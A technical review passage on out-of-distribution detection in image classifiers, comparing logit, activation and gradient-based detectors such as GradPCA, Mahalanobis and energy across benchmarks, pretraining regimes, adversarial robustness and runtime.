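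This result favours activations for detection, but it applies only partly to anomalies. The methods learned from labelled examples of the concept, whereas an anomaly detector has no labelled examples of the anomalies it must find. The activation methods also used activations from after the pronoun had entered the text, while the gradient methods used gradients from one step earlier, which the pronoun affected only through the loss. This difference may have made detection easier with activations.

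Drechsel and Herbold also needed labelled validation examples to find the best single layer, which detected the concept better than all layers together in 84% of comparisons. Someone looking for unknown anomalies has no such examples, and in the quirky models the best layer varied with the task.

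## How the detectors compare on the same models

The same detector can get very different results on two networks trained for the same task. Energy, for example, had an AUROC of 50% on Chen and colleagues' ResNet-50 and 86% on Guan and colleagues'. Comparing feature maps across papers is therefore risky. The most useful evidence comes from Seleznova and colleagues, who ran logit, activation and gradient detectors on the same networks.

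The comparison used two publicly available networks for each of three ID datasets. One network in each pair was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger image collection, and then trained on the ID dataset, while the other was trained from scratch on the ID dataset alone. The CIFAR networks were tested on six OOD datasets of house numbers, textures and scenes. For the ImageNet-1K networks, the OOD data were iNaturalist, SUN, Places and textures, and the ID images came from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the same thousand classes.

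The table gives average AUROCs as percentages, with the pretrained network first in each pair. DICE removes most of the head's weights before computing a logit score.

| Detector | Feature map | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Logits | 86.2 / 90.6 | 82.1 / 82.1 | 61.7 / 71.5 |
| Energy | Logits | 78.0 / 90.9 | 85.5 / 84.3 | 67.6 / 83.9 |
| DICE | Logits from a thinned head | 34.7 / 88.7 | 93.2 / 82.8 | 70.6 / 91.7 |
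| Mahalanobis | Activations | 98.4 / 90.4 | 90.7 / 83.7 | 74.7 / 43.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | Activations | 99.0 / 94.1 | 92.2 / 83.9 | 73.0 / 61.3 |
| NCI | Activations and head weights | 96.4 / 95.3 | 85.1 / 81.8 | 74.4 / 77.3 |
| Guan's PCA | Activations and logits | 91.0 / 92.6 | 92.6 / 85.6 | 74.9 / 87.4 |
| Kernel PCA (CoRP) | Activations | – / 93.7 | – / 87.7 | 78.8 / 78.7 |
| GradOrth | Loss gradient, head | 79.7 / 92.0 | 92.9 / 85.5 | 66.1 / 90.3 |
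| Projected gradients | Parameter gradient | 93.2 / 84.9 | 87.9 / 76.6 | 73.6 / 78.0 |
| GradPCA | Output gradient, head | 96.0 / 92.9 | 94.0 / 86.0 | 82.1 / 90.2 |

Two kernel PCA figures are missing because the printed rows for the pretrained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks are identical in all but one entry, so at least one row must be wrong.

Five different detectors have the best result on at least one of the six networks. GradPCA never fails badly on any of them. Its average is 90.2%, compared with 87.3% for Guan's PCA, and its worst result is 82.1%. DICE has the best result on one ImageNet-1K network but falls to 34.7% on a CIFAR-10 network. By average AUROC, GradPCA ranks in the top three on four of the six networks and comes fourth and sixth on the CIFAR-10 networks, although Seleznova and colleagues write that it ranks in the top three in virtually every setting. A version of GAIA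 is the best detector on both CIFAR networks trained from scratch. GAIA looks for irregularities in maps of how strongly each part of the image influences the output. Like GradPCA, it uses gradients, but it takes them with respect to the input instead of the weights, and it doesn't fit a subspace.

The 43.6% for Mahalanobis is the average of an AUROC of 92% on textures and AUROCs between 23% and 31% on the other three datasets. The plain PCA residual fails in a similar way, which Guan and colleagues traced to the shorter activation vectors of OOD images. The same cause seems likely for Mahalanobis, since the detector didn't rescale the vectors.

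Seleznova and colleagues ran one near-OOD test, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data. Nearest neighbours on the activations beat GradPCA on both networks, 96.0% to 93.7% on the pretrained one and 89.4% to 86.3% on the other. Mahalanobis came within a point of GradPCA on both. The test didn't include GradOrth or either PCA detector, so it can't rank the subspace methods. It provides no evidence that a gradient subspace is better than simple distances at near-OOD detection.

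### What pretraining changes

Seleznova and colleagues explain the shifting ranks by dividing detectors into two kinds. Regularity-based detectors, such as Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and GradPCA, model where in-distribution data lie. Abnormality-based detectors, such as energy and GAIA, detect unusual behaviour in the network. They claim that pretraining helps the first kind and hurts the second, probably because general-purpose features suppress the unusual behaviour that the second kind relies on.

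Taken literally, the claim fits CIFAR-10 fairly well. Energy loses 13 points with pretraining, while Mahalanobis gains 8 and GradPCA gains 3. The claim is half right on CIFAR-100, where the regularity-based detectors gain 3 to 11 points but energy also gains one. It mostly fails on ImageNet-1K, where GradPCA loses 8 points, Guan's PCA loses 12 and GradOrth loses 24, while kernel PCA barely changes. Only Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours improve there, and both started from very poor results.

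The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that pretraining usually widens the lead of subspace and distance methods over energy, even on ImageNet-1K, where most detectors get worse. The next table gives that lead in AUROC points, first for the network trained from scratch and then for the pretrained one.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradPCA | 2.0 → 18.0 | 1.8 → 8.5 | 6.4 → 14.5 |
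| Guan's PCA | 1.7 → 13.1 | 1.3 → 7.1 | 3.5 → 7.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.2 → 21.0 | −0.4 → 6.7 | −22.5 → 5.4 |
| GradOrth | 1.1 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 7.4 | 6.5 → −1.5 |

GradOrth is the exception because its score is an output factor multiplied by a projected activation length. An unreliable softmax can therefore make it detect less well, along with the confidence scores.

Even the weaker version rests on three pairs of networks, and pretraining is not the only difference within a pair. For CIFAR, the pretrained network is a ResNetV2-50 and the other is a ResNet-34. For ImageNet-1K, one network has 101 layers and the other has 50. A seventh network in the same paper, a ViT-B/16 also trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K, is further evidence against a general rule. Pretraining didn't visibly hurt confidence scores on that model, where energy reached 90.2%, ahead of Mahalanobis (88.3%) and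 nearest neighbours (88.4%) and only slightly behind GradPCA (91.4%).

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the architecture fixed and tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet-1K but with different recipes, including adversarial training, image augmentation and contrastive learning. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard recipe (rank correlation 0.38), and fell slightly beyond it (−0.08). SCALE and ReAct, which reshape activations, had much larger drops under modern recipes, while a detector based on correlations between features at several depths hardly changed.

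Krumpl and colleagues' explanation is that strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images, compresses the activations and narrows the range of the maximum logit, so ID and OOD scores overlap more. Detectors that model the geometry or statistics of the features were less affected. This agrees with the weaker claim about pretraining, but it also means the details of the training recipe can matter as much as the choice between pretraining and training from scratch. The study includes ViM and GradNorm but not GradPCA, so it can't show how gradient subspaces respond.

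### A comparison based on ranks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied the same problem with statistical tests. They trained a VGG-13, a plain convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. They did this for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They compared about twenty scores, including energy, GradNorm, ViM, NECO, Guan's PCA and kernel PCA. They used CLIP to sort the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups.

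Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's main measure is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. They sort all test images by confidence and accept them one at a time, most confident first. After each step, they record the share of all images that have been accepted and labelled wrongly, then average these shares. Any label for an OOD image counts as wrong. With two correctly classified ID images and two OOD images, the ideal order gives 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.5, an average of 0.19. Swapping the middle two images raises the average to 0.25. When they test OOD detection, they drop ID images that the classifier gets wrong, so a detector gets no credit for treating them as OOD.

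The statistical analysis has three steps:

1. Rank the scores separately for each combination of ID data, OOD data, training method and measure. The Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
2. Compare the scores in pairs, with a correction for the large number of comparisons.
3. Collect the scores into groups in which no pair differs significantly. If A differs from C but neither differs from B, the groups are A with B and B with C.

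Each setting has a set of joint winners. On the VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit were among the winners on near-OOD data. On mid- and far-OOD data, the winners were mostly detectors that use distances to class prototypes, neighbours or decision boundaries. On the vision transformer, GradNorm and the kernel PCA residual stayed competitive at every distance. GradNorm did better with many classes and kernel PCA with few.

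Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the difference to neural collapse. On Tiny ImageNet, the VGG-13's activations clustered tightly around class means that aligned with the head's weights, so similarity to a class prototype was a good test. The transformer's activations collapsed less and kept more structure from pretraining, which made class means a poorer summary. Projecting an image onto the principal subspace of its predicted class improved detection with the transformer, especially for GradNorm. They conclude that the learned representation matters more than how sophisticated the score is.

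These results partly agree with Seleznova and colleagues. Confidence scores do well on a network trained from scratch, but only for near-OOD data, and kernel PCA does well on a pretrained one. GradNorm fits this pattern less well, because it is partly a confidence score but was among the best detectors on the pretrained transformer. Its success isn't evidence that gradients help, because its score can be computed without them.

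The study compares only two architectures, one for each kind of training, so it can't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of the transformer. Many of the ranked combinations also use the same trained networks, so they are not independent, and the tests may overstate how many differences are significant.

### The tables compare detectors, not feature maps

None of these studies changes only the feature map. In Seleznova and colleagues' tables, Guan's PCA uses a residual divided by the activation length and multiplied by energy, kernel PCA uses a plain residual, and GradPCA uses a projection ratio. GradPCA, Mahalanobis and projected gradients also use class labels to fit the ID data, while kernel PCA and nearest neighbours do not.

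The detectors also differ in how much data and tuning they received. On ImageNet-1K, GradPCA learned from the whole training set, Mahalanobis from 50,000 images and nearest neighbours from 10,000, or about ten per class. Nearest neighbours might need the extra data, though GradPCA hardly does. The team ran NCI without its length term, which Liu and Qin rely on more heavily for ImageNet-1K. For kernel PCA, they tried three kernel widths and used the one that worked best on ImageNet-1K everywhere, although Fang and colleagues say the width needs tuning for each ID dataset. Fixed settings are fair in that users rarely have the right OOD data for tuning, but a low score may then reflect a poor setting rather than a poor feature map.

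The most serious problem is that the default GradPCA is almost certainly an activation detector on ImageNet-1K. Its lead over kernel PCA (3 points on one network and 12 on the other) would then come from the projection ratio, the class means or the kernel, not from gradients.

A test to isolate the effect of the feature map would take one network and one set of training images, and extract the logits, one layer's activations and the same layer's gradients. It would fit the same kind of PCA to each and use the same score. Running every map with both class means and individual images would show how much the labels contribute. The projected-gradient experiments come closest, since Wu and colleagues applied one nearest-neighbour score to both gradients and activations. But they took gradients from the whole network and activations from only the last hidden layer, so depth differed as well as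 the feature map.

Tuning on OOD data can distort comparisons in a less obvious way. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examines methods that learn from example OOD images how to combine several detector scores. Researchers usually test such a method on new images from the same OOD datasets. Over a sequence of these methods, the reported results improved, but results on OOD datasets left out of the fitting did not. The methods had apparently learned to recognise particular datasets. Choosing a single constant on a benchmark's designated validation dataset caused no such inflation, so choosing one kernel width or exponent that way is probably a minor concern.

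### OpenOOD and a harder ImageNet test

OpenOOD reduces some of these differences by giving every detector the same datasets and trained networks. According to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), the benchmark provides ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, and uses a standard ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. It summarises results by AUROC.

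*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that its own method, PLF, is the only method in the top three on all four of these benchmarks. PLF's settings came from an automatic search on ID and OOD validation images. For CIFAR-10, the OOD validation set was 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet categories. This follows OpenOOD's rules, but some of the near-OOD test images for CIFAR-10 also come from Tiny ImageNet.

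*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a newer benchmark, suggests that part of the apparent progress depends on the choice of OOD datasets. It takes its OOD images from inside the ImageNet-1K validation set, so detectors get little help from differences in how two collections were photographed or selected. Of 21 detectors, a member of the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 points of the best on every network. Methods that reshape activations or weights, a group that includes DICE, ReAct and SCALE, were the weakest. By contrast, DICE came first and Mahalanobis last on Seleznova and colleagues' ImageNet-1K network trained from scratch.

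Even the best combination of network and detector accepted 64.4% of the OOD images at the usual threshold. EVA02-L, the strongest network on the other datasets, averaged an FPR95 of 21.2% on them and 65.0% on this one.

Errors in the older datasets also affect the scores. Some of their "OOD" images show ImageNet-1K classes, so a detector that correctly accepts one is marked wrong. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* compares 11 popular OOD datasets with cleaned subsets and finds that cleaning lowers the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, a larger change than most of the gaps between competing detectors.

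### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

A more basic criticism is that these methods can't do the task, however good the benchmark. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that a classifier has no reason to learn features that distinguish unknown classes from known ones. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on photographs of dogs. The features that distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks also fit dogs, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%.

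To measure how general the problem is, the team trained an "oracle" for each of four ImageNet-1K networks, a linear classifier that learns from labelled ID and OOD activations, which no real detector has. Even the oracle made many errors on the harder datasets. The team calls this remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle is linear and a curved boundary might separate the same activations better, as the kernel in CoRP sometimes does. The argument is strongest where ID and OOD activations coincide.

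In a second experiment, which bears directly on spectral detectors, the team ran PCA on ID and OOD activations together, kept between 32 and 256 components and applied the Mahalanobis distance within that subspace. Using the OOD data to choose the number of components raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle that was due to imperfect use of the features. But the useful directions did not transfer across kinds of OOD data. On one transformer, the top 32 components for unseen ImageNet classes improved detection of those classes but made detection much worse on textures and iNaturalist. ID data alone therefore can't determine which directions will be useful, so each rule for choosing a subspace is a guess about the kind of OOD input that will arrive.

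Some of this criticism no longer applies if an input counts as ID whenever the model can classify it correctly, as Seleznova and colleagues propose. A detector then only has to predict when the classifier will fail, not where an image came from, and AUGRC measures something close to that. Flagging ambiguous ID photographs is less of a problem under this definition, because the classifier may well get them wrong. But the definition doesn't help with the dogs that the network labels as cats. Those are failures under either definition, and a detector based on the same activations still can't detect them.

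Gradients from earlier layers might avoid this limitation, because the penultimate activations don't determine them. The oracle experiment didn't test such gradients, since it covered only the activations. A fair test would be to train the same kind of oracle on gradients from an earlier block and on that block's activations. If the gradient oracle did clearly better, the gradients would contain information about OOD inputs that is missing from the activations. Even then, a detector without OOD examples would have to find the right directions.

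### Can an attacker imitate an ID gradient?

In arguing for gradients, Seleznova and colleagues claim that an attacker can imitate ID activations but would struggle to imitate ID gradients, which have many more dimensions. For the claim about activations, they cite a 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten proposed detectors of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Several of the detectors used hidden activations, including one that estimated how densely training data surround an image's activations in the last hidden layer. To defeat that detector, Carlini and Wagner added a term to the attack that rewarded high density, and the resulting images fooled both the classifier and the detector. Their work shows that using hidden activations does not protect a detector from an attacker who knows how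 it works. They did not test PCA detectors of the kind that OOD research now uses, and their inputs were altered ID images, not photographs of new objects.

Seleznova and colleagues don't attack GradPCA or any activation detector, so their claim about gradients is a conjecture. The claim is wrong for gradients of the head, because an input that reproduces an ID image's activations also reproduces its gradient.

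The claim could be true for earlier layers, but the number of dimensions is a weak reason to believe it. High dimension makes it unlikely that a random vector lies near a small subspace, but an attacker can deliberately change every pixel and measure the effect on the projection ratio until it passes the threshold. The whole gradient doesn't have to match that of any particular ID image, because the detector checks only the ratio.

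A test may also make a detector look impossible to fool when it is only difficult to attack. Many networks use ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and leave positive values unchanged. The backpropagated signal can jump when a unit switches on or off and stay flat in between, which gives poor guidance to an attack that follows the slope of the projection ratio. An attacker could get around this by using a smooth approximation of the ReLU while searching for the image. A convincing test would include such an attack, allow the same amount of change to the image for activation and gradient detectors, and use the same layer for both.

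### Speed and memory

Seleznova and colleagues also timed some of the detectors on one graphics card, in batches of 128 images. The table shows how many images each detector processed per second, counting the time to load the data.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNetV2-50 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | ImageNet-1K, ResNetV2-101 | ImageNet-1K, ResNetV2-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2,815 | 5,750 | 458 | 476 |
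| Mahalanobis | 2,538 | 4,915 | 363 | 376 |
| Nearest neighbours | 449 | 1,462 | 88 | 89 |
| GAIA-A | 139 | 247 | 303 | 245 |
| GradPCA | 2,654 | 2,440 | 103 | 128 |

GradPCA slows detection only slightly on the larger CIFAR-10 network but halves the speed on the smaller one. On ImageNet-1K it is about four times slower than energy, though faster than a nearest-neighbour search through only 10,000 stored images. GradPCA ran in one software framework and most of the other detectors in another, so small differences in speed mean little. The timings leave out GradOrth and both PCA detectors, which would have been the closest comparisons.

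Energy needs no preparation, while GradPCA took about two minutes to prepare on CIFAR-10, ten on CIFAR-100 and an hour and a half on ImageNet-1K, roughly the time of one pass through the training data.

Most of GradPCA's extra computation on ImageNet-1K looks avoidable. On the network trained from scratch, projecting one gradient onto the 432 components takes about 885 million multiplications. If the gradient is just the activations repeated, using a single copy gives the same score with fewer than a million multiplications and without a backward pass.
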